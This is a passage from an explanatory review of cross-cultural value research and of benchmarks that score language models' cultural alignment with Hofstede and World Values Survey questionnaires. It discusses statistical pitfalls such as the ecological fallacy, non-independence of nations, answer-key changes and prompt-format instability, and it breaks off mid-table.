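The gaps weren't random, because early, small societies mostly had no writing and their beliefs left little trace. Suppose that people in a region had always believed in a punishing god, but began to write only after their society had grown to a million people. If every century before then counts as "no god," the belief will seem to have begun after the society grew. When Beheim's team stopped treating missing entries as absences, the result reversed, and moralizing gods came first. They didn't consider that result reliable either, because so much data was missing.

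Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021 and later published a new analysis with more data, which again found that moralizing gods did not drive the growth of societies. *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023) tested part of the proposed mechanism among living believers in 15 cultures. People who saw their god as more concerned with morality were not reliably more cooperative toward distant strangers of the same religion. This weakens the idea that a god's interest in morality is enough to make people cooperate, but what happened thousands of years ago is still an open question.

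### What the lasting findings have in common

Sample size doesn't explain which findings lasted. The Moral Machine collected almost 40 million decisions, but the cultural differences it found are still hard to interpret. The most durable result is that people everywhere find sacrificing someone more acceptable in the switch dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma. Researchers only had to compare answers to the two dilemmas within each country to establish this. If Japanese participants are unusually young or avoid extreme answers, this affects both dilemmas and mostly cancels out, but it would bias a comparison of how acceptable Japanese and American participants find sacrifice.

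Narrow cultural differences have held up better than broad ones. East Asians' greater tendency to explain behavior by the situation has reappeared in new samples. The broader contrasts it was supposed to illustrate, between independent and interdependent selves or between holistic and analytic minds, turned out to consist of separate traits when researchers measured several traits in more than two regions. Comparing only Japan and the United States could not have shown this, because any two countries can be placed at opposite ends of a single scale.

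These are only five cases, and researchers retested them because they were famous, so they can't show how often cultural findings fail in general. The rice theory doesn't fit the pattern, because it is broad and has survived so far, but its strongest test covered only two farms.

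## From a country's average to a person, and from countries to causes

An accurate country score can still mislead people who use it for something other than comparing countries. Developers can't infer what one user values from a country's average alone, and researchers can't use averages alone to explain why some countries are richer or more democratic than others.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of groups is also true of the people in them. A manager commits it by expecting a new Swedish colleague to be an individualist because Sweden tops the ranking. A researcher commits it by concluding that two traits go together in individuals because their national averages do. Hofstede warned against this reasoning when he wrote, "Cultures are not king-size individuals" (quoted in Komisarof and Akaliyski).

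A little arithmetic shows how different the two levels can be. Suppose that a survey measures two traits in many countries, and that a share *s* of the variation in each trait lies between countries. Then

correlation among all respondents = *s* × (correlation between country averages) + (1 − *s*) × (correlation within countries)

If *s* is 0.12 and the traits are unrelated within each country, a correlation of −0.8 between country averages produces a correlation of only −0.10 among all respondents, even though the traits look like near-opposites on a chart of countries. A correlation of just 0.11 within countries would bring the correlation among all respondents to zero.

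Individualism and collectivism may be a real case of this. Hofstede put them at opposite ends of one scale, so no country can score high on both. Psychologists who study individuals often measure them separately, since someone can strongly value both independence and family loyalty. *Opposite Ends of the Same Stick?* compared six questionnaires that give people two separate scores, using published results from 148 studies and original data from 27.

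| Questionnaire by | Correlation between persons (original data) | Correlation between sample averages | Items in contrasting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triandis | Negative | Strongly negative | 83% |
| Takata | About zero | Strongly negative | 90% |
| Oyserman | Positive | Strongly negative | 44% |
| Kim and Leung | About zero | Strongly negative | 15 to 36% |
| Gudykunst | About zero | About zero | 15 to 36% |
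| Singelis | About zero | About zero | 15 to 36% |

On three of the questionnaires, people who scored high on individualism didn't tend to score low on collectivism, but samples with high average individualism had low average collectivism. The evidence on averages is thin because some questionnaires had few samples. The choice of questionnaire mattered at least as much as whether the comparison was between people or between sample averages. Triandis and Takata wrote most of their items as contrasting pairs, which builds some of the opposition between individualism and collectivism into the wording.

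Only Singelis's questionnaire covered enough countries to compare national averages, and the two traits were still unrelated at that level. Hofstede's individualism scores did correlate with both in the expected directions (0.42 with individualism and −0.61 with collectivism). So the single scale summarizes countries reasonably well on some measures, but a user from a collectivist country may well value independence too.

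### How much of the variation lies between countries

The more people within a country differ from each other, the less you can learn about any one of them from the country's average. Researchers measure this by the share of all variation that lies between countries. That share would be 100 percent if countries differed but everyone within each country agreed, and zero if every country had the same average.

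Gerhart and Fang reanalyzed Hofstede's IBM data and found that 1 to 7 percent of the variation lay between countries, in line with his own figure of 4.2. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's four original dimensions or close equivalents. Across 32 countries and regions, they found that 16 to 21 percent of the variation in cultural values lay between countries and the rest, about 80 percent, within them.

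That conclusion needs correcting because each data point in the analysis was the average of a whole sample. The 80 percent is therefore variation between samples from the same country, such as students in one study and managers in another, and differences in the studies' methods. The analysis left out variation between people within each sample. Including it would have made the countries' share smaller, so 16 to 21 percent is probably too high for individual people.

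Taras and colleagues also argued that other groupings fit values better than countries do. Occupation accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, and for more of the variation in individualism than country did. It accounted for less of the variation in masculinity than country did (12.8 percent compared with 18.5). They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have more in common with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. This is plausible for attitudes to bosses, but a study of sample averages can't show it for individual lawyers.

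By contrast, *A New Way to Look at the Data* found that individuals' answers differed more between countries than between genders, ages, incomes, levels of education or religious denominations. Even so, groups of all kinds were very similar, and the answers of two groups overlapped by 93 percent on average. In an example from Science Trends' *People from different countries, age groups and with different formal education level*, British and Polish answers overlap by about 86 percent. If both sets of answers are bell-shaped, a random person from the higher-scoring country outscores one from the other about 60 percent of the time.

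The share also depends on the topic. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) analyzed data from three large surveys, including World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. People in different countries agreed on their priorities more than they disagreed. Values related to autonomy, relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. Only conformity values showed the pattern expected if each country had its own shared view. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, the groups differed most on moral attitudes to personal and sexual matters.

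The newer individualism indexes rely largely on questions about conformity and sexual morality, so a country's score on them may be more informative about its people than its score on a typical value. By contrast, *Personality traits across countries* (2017) found that country explained only 1.8 percent of the variation in personality traits.

Random measurement error adds to the measured variation within countries, so all of these shares understate the importance of countries. If 30 percent of the variation within countries were error, a measured share of 12 percent would mean a true share of about 16 percent.

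### Guessing a person's values from their country

Suppose that 12 percent of the variation in a value lies between countries, a figure between Hofstede's and the meta-analysis's. If the total variance is 1, country averages have a standard deviation of √0.12, or 0.35, and people within a country have one of √0.88, or 0.94. If one country's average is a standard deviation above the mean of all countries and another's is a standard deviation below it, the two averages differ by 0.69. Dividing by 0.94 gives the usual measure of effect size, *d*, which is about 0.74.

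Psychologists would call that a fairly large difference. But if people's values follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring country outscores a random person from the lower-scoring one only about 70 percent of the time. Anyone who used the two people's countries to guess which of them scored higher would be wrong about 30 percent of the time.

A developer usually has just one user and wants to know whether that person is above or below average. For a user from the higher country, guessing "above" would be right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The table shows how these figures change with the share:

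| Share of variation between countries | Effect size *d* | Person from the higher country outscores one from the lower | Person from the higher country is above the overall average | Reduction in typical error from knowing the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (personality traits) | 0.27 | 58% | 55% | 1% |
| 4.2% (Hofstede's IBM data) | 0.42 | 62% | 58% | 2% |
| 12% (the example) | 0.74 | 70% | 64% | 6% |
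| 21% (top of the meta-analysis's range) | 1.03 | 77% | 70% | 11% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 2.00 | 92% | 84% | 29% |

The last column compares guessing a user's exact score from their country's average with guessing the same score for everyone. When 12 percent of the variation lies between countries, using the country's average makes the typical guess only 6 percent more accurate. Even if half of the variation lay between countries, most of the uncertainty about a single user's score would remain.

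The distance between the two countries also matters. A typical pair is about half as far apart as the pair in the example, so at 12 percent, the person from the higher-scoring country has the higher score about 60 percent of the time. For countries at opposite extremes, each two standard deviations from the mean, the figure is about 85 percent. Location can therefore help distinguish Swedes from Egyptians on some topics, but it is a poor way to distinguish Germans from Canadians. A few words from the user about what they want could easily be more informative than location.

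### Whether nations are the right unit

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues argue in *On “Nationology”* (2021) that culture is by definition collective, so focusing on individual differences within countries contradicts the concept. They rely on what they call the "miracle of aggregation", in which averaging removes random differences between people and leaves a nation's central tendency. They compare national culture to a gravitational field that draws people toward this tendency, while subcultures also pull on them.

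The statistical part of this argument is right. In the 12 percent example, the average of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a standard error of about 0.03, while country averages have a standard deviation of 0.35. A survey can therefore measure a country's average precisely even though the average is a poor guide to any one citizen. But averaging doesn't remove errors that a whole country shares, such as those from a bad translation.

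Choosing nations rather than some other group is harder to defend in general. People in a country share influences because schools, laws and media are largely national, and Minkov and Hofstede reported in 2012 that the regions of a country tend to resemble each other in their values. But some borders have little to do with culture. Taras and colleagues point to Nigeria, which Britain created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. National averages alone can't show that a nation *causes* its people's values, as the gravity comparison implies it does, because people in the same country may also share a religion, a language or a level of income.

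Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, treat comparing societies and comparing individual minds as separate traditions with different goals. This distinction resolves much of the dispute, since even Taras and colleagues accept national averages in studies of national outcomes, such as income per person.

### Countries are not independent cases

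Studies of national outcomes usually plot each country as one point, then test whether, for example, more individualist countries are richer. The standard test assumes that each point is independent evidence, but countries borrow from their neighbors and inherit from common ancestors.

Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are all individualist, and all have legal systems based largely on English common law. British settlers took both individualism and common law to the other four countries, so the five are closer to one case with four copies than to five separate cases of the two going together. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton.

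Suppose 60 countries consist of 12 groups of five related countries, and that countries in the same group correlate at 0.8 with each other on both individualism and some outcome. By a standard formula for grouped data, the variance of the estimated relationship is 1 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.56, times what it would be if the countries were independent. The 60 countries therefore provide only about as much information as 17 independent ones. A correlation of 0.26 is statistically significant with 60 independent countries, but with 17 it has to reach about 0.48.

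Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how closely countries resemble their neighbors and their linguistic relatives. They used language as a sign of shared cultural ancestry, which can connect distant places such as Spain and Argentina. Ancestry and location often explained more than half of the differences between countries. They found strong evidence that ancestry mattered for individualism, but the evidence for location was unclear. Both mattered for the traditional–secular axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map.

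Few researchers correct for this. Among 50 of the most cited cross-national articles on cultural values, only 8 percent included even one analysis that tried to, compared with 42 percent of 50 articles on economic development. Articles in more prestigious journals were, if anything, less likely to try.

To test how often this could produce false relationships, Claessens and colleagues simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other. An ordinary regression should find a false relationship about 5 percent of the time. It found one 77 percent of the time when both variables strongly followed geography, and 36 percent of the time when both strongly followed cultural ancestry.

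The usual remedies still left many false positives. Comparing countries only within the same continent left a false positive rate of 35 percent in the geographic simulation, and comparing them only within the same language family left 32 percent in the cultural one. Countries within such a group still vary in how closely they are related. A model that used the degree of relatedness between every pair of languages eliminated the excess false positives in the cultural simulation. A similar model based on distance reduced the rate in the geographic simulation from 77 to 23 percent, which is still far too high.

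### Published correlations after correction

Claessens and colleagues then reanalyzed 12 published relationships, six about economic development and six about values. They chose only relationships whose original result they could reproduce, and registered the list before adding any corrections. Most of the correlations shrank, some by as much as half. For six of the 12, the corrected 95 percent interval included zero, so the data were compatible with no relationship. Four of those six were economic relationships corrected for location, and two were values relationships corrected for cultural ancestry.

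Earlier reanalyses found similar problems. One examined 25 studies linking modern national outcomes to historical conditions, and more than half of the relationships weakened after correcting for location. Another found that many well-known links between infectious disease and countries' political attitudes or institutions didn't hold up.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that a relationship is false. Some of the reanalyzed studies covered only 28 countries, and a correction leaves even less independent information, so a real but modest effect could easily disappear. Claessens and colleagues mostly reanalyzed the simplest version of each result, without the control variables that the original researchers added later. Twelve relationships are too few to estimate how much of the literature is wrong, but they show that the problem isn't confined to simulations.

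Treating related countries as independent casts the most doubt on the weakest correlations. Hofstede's count of more than 400 significant correlations with outside data is less impressive if the tests did this. But the newest individualism index correlates at 0.86 with national income, and even if the countries behind that figure were equivalent to only 17 independent ones, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.65 to 0.95. Chance is then an unlikely explanation, but a shared history that made some countries both rich and individualist could also explain the correlation.

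Comparing people within the same country avoids some of these difficulties. Suppose a developer finds that users in individualist countries prefer blunter answers. The cause could be individualism, or something else that English-speaking and northern European countries share. If the more individualist users within Brazil, Japan and Egypt also prefer blunter answers, individualism becomes a more credible explanation, and the developer has evidence about people, not only about countries.

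## How cultural alignment benchmarks score a language model

Researchers measure a language model's cultural alignment by giving it survey questions and finding the country whose score is closest to the model's. Tao and colleagues did this with the ten items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, comparing five OpenAI models with 107 countries and territories. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used the 24 value questions of Hofstede's VSM 2013 to compare six models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek with the United States and China.

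### From a questionnaire to a distance

Some survey questions make little sense for a machine, so Luther and Brown reworded them. For example, they asked how often the average person feels nervous rather than how often the model does. They left the ten questions about an ideal job unchanged. The model therefore answers some questions as if for itself and others about people in general, while the human respondents described their own health, happiness and nervousness. People's beliefs about their compatriots can differ from what those compatriots report about themselves.

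The prompt then describes the respondent the model should answer as. Tao's team described the respondent as "an average human being", gave the question and its answer options, and asked for a number without reasons. They repeated this with nine other descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results. They tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI discontinued it. For cultural prompting, they added that the person was born in a particular country and lives there.

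A model that follows the default instruction literally should land near the middle of the map, where the average human being is. If it lands near the Scandinavian countries, it may misrepresent the average person, or the instruction may have hardly affected its answers, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers also have to choose a temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Tao's team set it to 0, which makes the answers almost the same every time. Luther and Brown wanted answers to vary as they would across a population, so they set it to 2. They ran the questionnaire 20 times in each condition to meet the minimum sample size in Hofstede's manual, but repeated runs of one model are not a sample of different people. DeepSeek-V3's uncertainty avoidance score was exactly 57.5 in all six conditions, which suggests that its answers to those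 questions barely varied.

Next, the researchers extract the numbers from the replies. Tao's team did this by hand when a model added an explanation. Refusals leave gaps in the data. GPT-3.5-turbo declined to answer the abortion question in 30 of 1,070 cases, and it has no score for Libya with cultural prompting because it refused to answer another question in all ten wordings.

To place a model on the map, Tao's team standardized its answers using the human averages and spreads, then applied the weights calculated from the human data. This plots the model as a single respondent on a map of country averages, which can exaggerate its position. If 60 percent of a country's people say that most people can be trusted, a model that always gives the most common answer will score as if all of them did.

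Luther and Brown averaged the 20 runs and used Hofstede's formulas. They chose the constants so that the scores for all 36 combinations of model, language and prompt would fit the 0 to 100 range as well as possible. Hofstede's manual instead requires researchers to anchor new scores to the published ones with matched human samples. Without that anchor, a model's distance from a country depends partly on which other models were in the study.

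The last step is the distance itself. Tao's team measured a straight line on the map, while Luther and Brown added up the gaps on all six dimensions. Here is their calculation for GPT-5, prompted in English without a country:

| | Power distance | Individualism | Masculinity | Uncertainty avoidance | Long-term orientation | Indulgence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's score | 22.5 | 85 | 65.75 | 26.25 | 45.25 | 78.5 | |
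| Gap to the United States | 17.5 | 6 | 3.75 | 19.75 | 19.25 | 10.5 | 76.75 |
| Gap to China | 57.5 | 65 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 41.75 | 54.5 | 222.75 |

Luther and Brown call a model strongly aligned with a country if the two differ by an average of at most 15 points per dimension, or 90 in total, and softly aligned if the average is 15 to 20 points. By this standard, GPT-5 is strongly aligned with the United States, although it is closer to China on masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Those two dimensions count as much as the others, even though they have replicated worst in human data.

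### What the two designs found

OpenAI's models leaned strongly Western on the map. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and Andorra, at 0.21, while Jordan was 4.10 away. The models consistently leaned toward self-expression. They varied more on the axis from traditional to secular values, with no trend over time.

Cultural prompting brought the models closer to most countries:

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries where naming it helped |
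|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

Results for individual countries differ widely from these averages. Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from a given country reduced its distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, but increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43 and from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. These increases are unexplained by how close GPT-4o already was to Finland and Switzerland, which only limited how much it could improve. Its distance from Taiwan also grew, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though it wasn't close to begin with.

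In Luther and Brown's study, four of the six models, including both DeepSeek models, were strongly aligned with the United States by default in English. The DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China even when the researchers wrote in Chinese and asked them to answer as a Chinese person. By contrast, GPT-4's default answers in English were closer to China.

Asking the models questions in Chinese reduced their combined distance from China's scores by 15 percent. Asking them in English how an average Chinese person would answer reduced it by 30 percent, from about 37 points per dimension to 26, which is still well outside the range for even a soft alignment.

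### A benchmark on which all countries look alike

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*. They gave Hofstede's questionnaire to five American and five Chinese models, which answered as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The scores clustered near the middle of most dimensions, whichever country the prompt named.

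This clustering makes plain distances misleading. India appeared to be the best-aligned country only because its published scores are close to the average of the 20 countries. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore proposed a "deviation ratio":

deviation ratio = (country's average gap from the 20-country average) / (model's average gap from the country)

The United States had the highest ratio, at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. Bangladesh had the lowest, at 0.59. A ratio below 1 means that the 20-country average is closer to the country's published scores than the models' answers are. This was the case for 15 of the 20 countries, including China, at 0.87.

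The Chinese models were also better aligned with the United States than with China. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, compared ChatGPT with the Chinese model ErnieBot and found distinct cultural perspectives. These results are compatible because two models can differ from each other while both are closer to the United States than to China.

Sukiennik and colleagues took their human scores from Hofstede's website and filled the gaps with scores from The Culture Factor's. The two sites now define individualism differently, so some countries in the ranking may have been scored against a different definition from the rest. *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool*, a post on Hofstede's site, warns against mixing the two sets of scores.

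### Advice and moral judgments

A model could give American answers to a questionnaire and still advise Indian users much as an Indian friend would. Tao and colleagues warned against assuming that survey answers predict behavior in ordinary conversations. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) therefore asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

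Jeripity Venkata then subtracted each country's World Values Survey value from the score for the models' advice. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey implied. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist, by 0.43 points, and Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes in the models' training data.

The survey comparison has a serious problem. Most of the question numbers in the audit belong to different questions in the World Values Survey questionnaire of 2017–2021:

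| Question | What the audit says it measures | What the questionnaire asks | Dilemmas compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in one's life | Seeing a therapist, missing a religious event |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Moving abroad, reporting a relative |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether more respect for authority would be good | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
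| Q71 | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving a degree, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | A woman's career after marriage |

If the audit used the survey's standard numbering, it judged advice on women's careers by how much people trust universities. The country values also suggest that it used this numbering. On Q71, China has the lowest possible value and Mexico the highest. That would be odd if Q71 measured deference to authority, but it makes sense if Q71 measures confidence in government, which is very high in China, and a low value means high confidence.

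The scale is doubtful too. Jeripity Venkata reports using the ends of the answer scale to rescale each country's average. Mexico's value of 5.00 would then mean that every Mexican in the survey had no confidence at all in the government. The rescaling more likely used the lowest and highest country averages, so a gap of 0.76 between the advice and the survey has no clear meaning. Neither the average gap nor the Japanese exception is reliable until someone repeats the comparison with the right questions.

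The ratings of the advice don't depend on the survey, and they still suggest an individualist lean. Advice to Americans averaged 4.23. When users writing in English named one of the nine other countries, the average was 3.71, and only India's average, 3.05, was close to the neutral value of 3. But the people in the dilemmas often state what they want. One says she doesn't want to give up her career, so a model that encourages her to keep it may be following her stated preference. The raters also knew which country each user came from, which could have influenced their ratings.

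In 2025, Simon Münker also used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to compare several models with people from 19 cultures. The models' answers understated the moral differences between those cultures, much like the clustering that Sukiennik and colleagues found. Larger models weren't consistently better. But some of the differences the models missed, such as Egyptians' higher ratings on every foundation, may partly reflect people's answering habits, so a model might have to imitate those habits as well as people's morals to match them.

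### How a perfect imitation would score

Individualism scores from the respondents in Gerlach and Eriksson's survey have a correlation of only 0.23 with Hofstede's published scores. Suppose that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of 20 points. A model that answered exactly as a country's respondents did would then miss that country's published score by about 20 points on average. A model that copied the respondents of another country picked at random would miss by about 23. The score would barely distinguish the two models, and neither would typically meet Luther and Brown's 15-point standard on this dimension.

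Better samples than Gerlach and Eriksson's students might come closer to the published scores. But Hofstede's manual rules out comparing new samples with those scores even for people, and a language model resembles IBM's employees of around 1970 even less than other people do.

The map has a much smaller problem of this kind, because its human positions come from the same ten questions that the model answers. A model that reproduced the full range of a country's answers would have the same position as the country, unless the country had changed since the surveys.

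### How the new individualism scores change the results

The Culture Factor's update of October 2023, which lowered the American individualism score from 91 to 60, shows how much a benchmark can depend on its answer key. Luther and Brown's distances match the older scores. Replacing only the American individualism score changes their results for the six models' default answers in English as follows:

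| Model | Distance from the United States, score of 91 | Distance from the United States, score of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.25 | 107.25 |
| GPT-5 | 76.75 | 95.75 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 | 160 |
| GPT-4 | 191.75 | 160.75 |

Three of the four strong alignments become soft ones. GPT-4o's answers are the same, but it moves from fourth place to first because its individualism score of 60.5 is almost identical to the new American score.

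The nearest country can change too. When Luther and Brown asked GPT-4 in English to answer as an average person from China, its scores were slightly closer to China than to the United States:

| Dimension | GPT-4's score | Gap to the United States | Gap to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 48.25 | 8.25 | 31.75 |
| Individualism, older scores | 34.25 | 56.75 | 14.25 |
| Masculinity | 74.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
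| Uncertainty avoidance | 82.5 | 36.5 | 52.5 |
| Long-term orientation | 44 | 18 | 43 |
| Indulgence | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Total | | 165 | 161 |

With an American individualism score of 60, the gap on that dimension shrinks from 56.75 to 25.75 and the total distance from the United States falls to 134. The distance from China can't fall below 146.75, even if China's new individualism score equals GPT-4's. The United States is now the nearest country, so a researcher using the newer scores would conclude that the prompt had failed to make GPT-4 answer more like a Chinese person than an American, while one using the older scores would conclude that it had succeeded.

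This example leaves the other five dimensions unchanged, although the update also replaced the scores for long-term orientation. The result was so close that raising Luther and Brown's constant for individualism by just over 2 points would also have reversed it.

Larger differences remain after the update. For each of the six models, the country closest to its default answers in English stays the same, whatever individualism score between 0 and 100 China receives. DeepSeek-V3, for example, would be 99.5 points from the United States and at least 223 from China.

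### The case for keeping the benchmarks

A survey benchmark needs few answers from a model. Tao's team found a model's default position on the map with only 100, by asking ten questions in ten wordings each, and other researchers can repeat the test on newer models with the same human data. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It again found that the default leaned Western. Naming a country partly corrected this, but some countries were still badly matched.

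The Western lean has therefore appeared on two questionnaires and in models from competing companies in two countries. Errors in the human scores can't easily explain why GPT-4o is 20 times as far from Jordan as from Finland. The studies share a weakness: each infers a model's values from short answers to survey questions, and those answers may change with the wording of the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad tested for this by rerunning the map with more varied instructions. The benchmarks are still useful evidence for the broad claim that models' default answers resemble those of Western populations, but they are much less useful for ranking similar models or for showing that a model has matched a particular country.

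Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, reject survey statistics altogether. Some benchmarks divide survey answers by class or education, but they argue that what a group regards as its own culture often has nothing to do with either. People in Portugal, for example, love fado music whatever their education. Branco and colleagues also object that comparing a model with survey results implies that it can handle only one culture well. This objection holds for a model's default answers, but cultural prompting tests whether one model can answer for many countries.

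One alternative benchmark is a set of 327 questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer, such as the year of the republican revolution. The questions don't name the country, so a model has to assume a Portuguese setting. A 70-billion-parameter model with extra training in Portuguese answered 40 percent correctly, compared with 26 percent for the model it was built from. On a more conventional set of questions about Portugal, the two models were less than 2 points apart.

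Part of that advantage comes from the test's design, since the guidelines favored questions that ChatGPT and similar models get wrong. The gap was only 1.5 points for a pair of smaller models. Scores can also depend heavily on what a model assumes about its user. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 36 to 78 percent when told to assume a Portuguese context.

But these are questions of fact, so a model can correctly date the founding of Portugal's republic and still wrongly predict how Portuguese people feel about divorce or obedience. To learn what people value, a developer still has to ask them, and a survey is the most practical way to ask thousands of people.

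## Whether a model's questionnaire answers measure anything stable

Researchers treat a model's survey answers as evidence of values that would also appear elsewhere. If they are right, the answers should stay roughly the same when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the order of the options. The answers should also be related to what the model writes outside questionnaires.

### Changing the format of a question

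Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered on four-point scales. They reversed the order of the options, and asked for either the number of an option or its wording. Neither change affects the meaning of the questions.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of answers across countries was 0.114, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A model can therefore seem to move from one country's views to another's because "very important" comes last instead of first. The real shifts may be larger, because the printed formula for the effect size gives half the difference between the two formats' averages when both formats have the same number of answers.

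Khan and colleagues also looked at hiring decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on long-term orientation (0.77) but almost none on power distance (0.02). Telling the model to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed some results. The survey test is better evidence of instability, because these changes to the prompt are less trivial than reversing a list of options, and a coach might reasonably judge a letter differently from an employer.

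The options a questionnaire offers can create an apparent value. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality, but their questions forced it to choose. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. Bigman and Gray had found much the same with people answering Moral Machine dilemmas. The forced choices are therefore no longer good evidence of a deep bias, although the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o would treat nationalities equally in practice. It may give them only because training rewards them.

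### Comparing noise with the differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad measured instability on the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. Their 12 models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but most were small open-weight models. Each model answered under 30 instructions, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. Nguyen and Ahmad also repeated one instruction ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model and question, they calculated

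noise-to-signal ratio = (*σ*seed + *σ*prompt) / *σ*culture

where *σ*seed is the standard deviation across the repetitions, *σ*prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 instructions, and *σ*culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. Above 1, the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. This happened in 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that had enough answers. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one and GPT-4o-mini on two.

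Despite its name, *σ*culture does not measure how much countries differ. It also depends on which models are in the study. If all 12 gave nearly the same answer to a question, even a little noise would produce a high ratio, even if every model were clearly closer to Sweden than to Egypt.

Adding the standard deviations of the two kinds of noise makes the ratio stricter than it needs to be. If *σ*seed is 0.3, *σ*prompt is 0.9 and *σ*culture is 1, the ratio is 1.2. But if the two kinds of noise are independent, their combined standard deviation is only 0.95. Benchmarks can also average over many wordings, and averaging ten answers with unrelated errors cuts the noise to about a third. The count of 49 is therefore more a reason to distrust single answers than carefully averaged ones.

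Averaging doesn't remove the effect of tone, because a friendly or combative instruction can shift the answers to all ten wordings in the same direction. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B's average position on the map by up to 2.4 units, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from all countries in Tao and colleagues' study (2.42). But Mistral-7B was the extreme case, and Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11.

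A question can also have a low ratio for most models while one model's answers are unstable. Four models consistently gave the most accepting answer on homosexuality, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered differently under 25 of the 29 other instructions than it did under the reference instruction. Llama 3.1-8B has no position on the map because it refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion every time. AceGPT-7B, a model developed for Arabic speakers, also has no position because it refused the question on national pride.

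The broad Western lean persisted despite all this. With a neutral tone, all ten models that could be placed on the map were on the self-expression side, including those from China. All the questions were in English, though, so the result may not hold in other languages.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

Stable answers can still mislead if they come from a habit, such as choosing high numbers. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) looked for such habits in 56 models, of which 46 were open-weight and ten were commercial. The commercial models included three versions of GPT-5.4 and three Claude models. The main test was a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also taken.

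For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item, since agreement means more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. On a scale from 1 to 5, Meyer and colleagues assume that, apart from random error,

average on forward-keyed items = trait + bias

average on reverse-keyed items = 6 − trait + bias

A more neurotic respondent scores higher on the first average and lower on the second. A respondent who tends to pick high numbers scores higher on both. If trait and bias are unrelated, it follows that

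covariance of the two averages = variance of bias − variance of trait

The correlation is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, it was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. Across all five personality traits, it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models.

An invented pair of models shows what can go wrong:

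| | Forward-keyed average | Reverse-keyed average | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | +1.0 |
| Model B | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | −1.0 |

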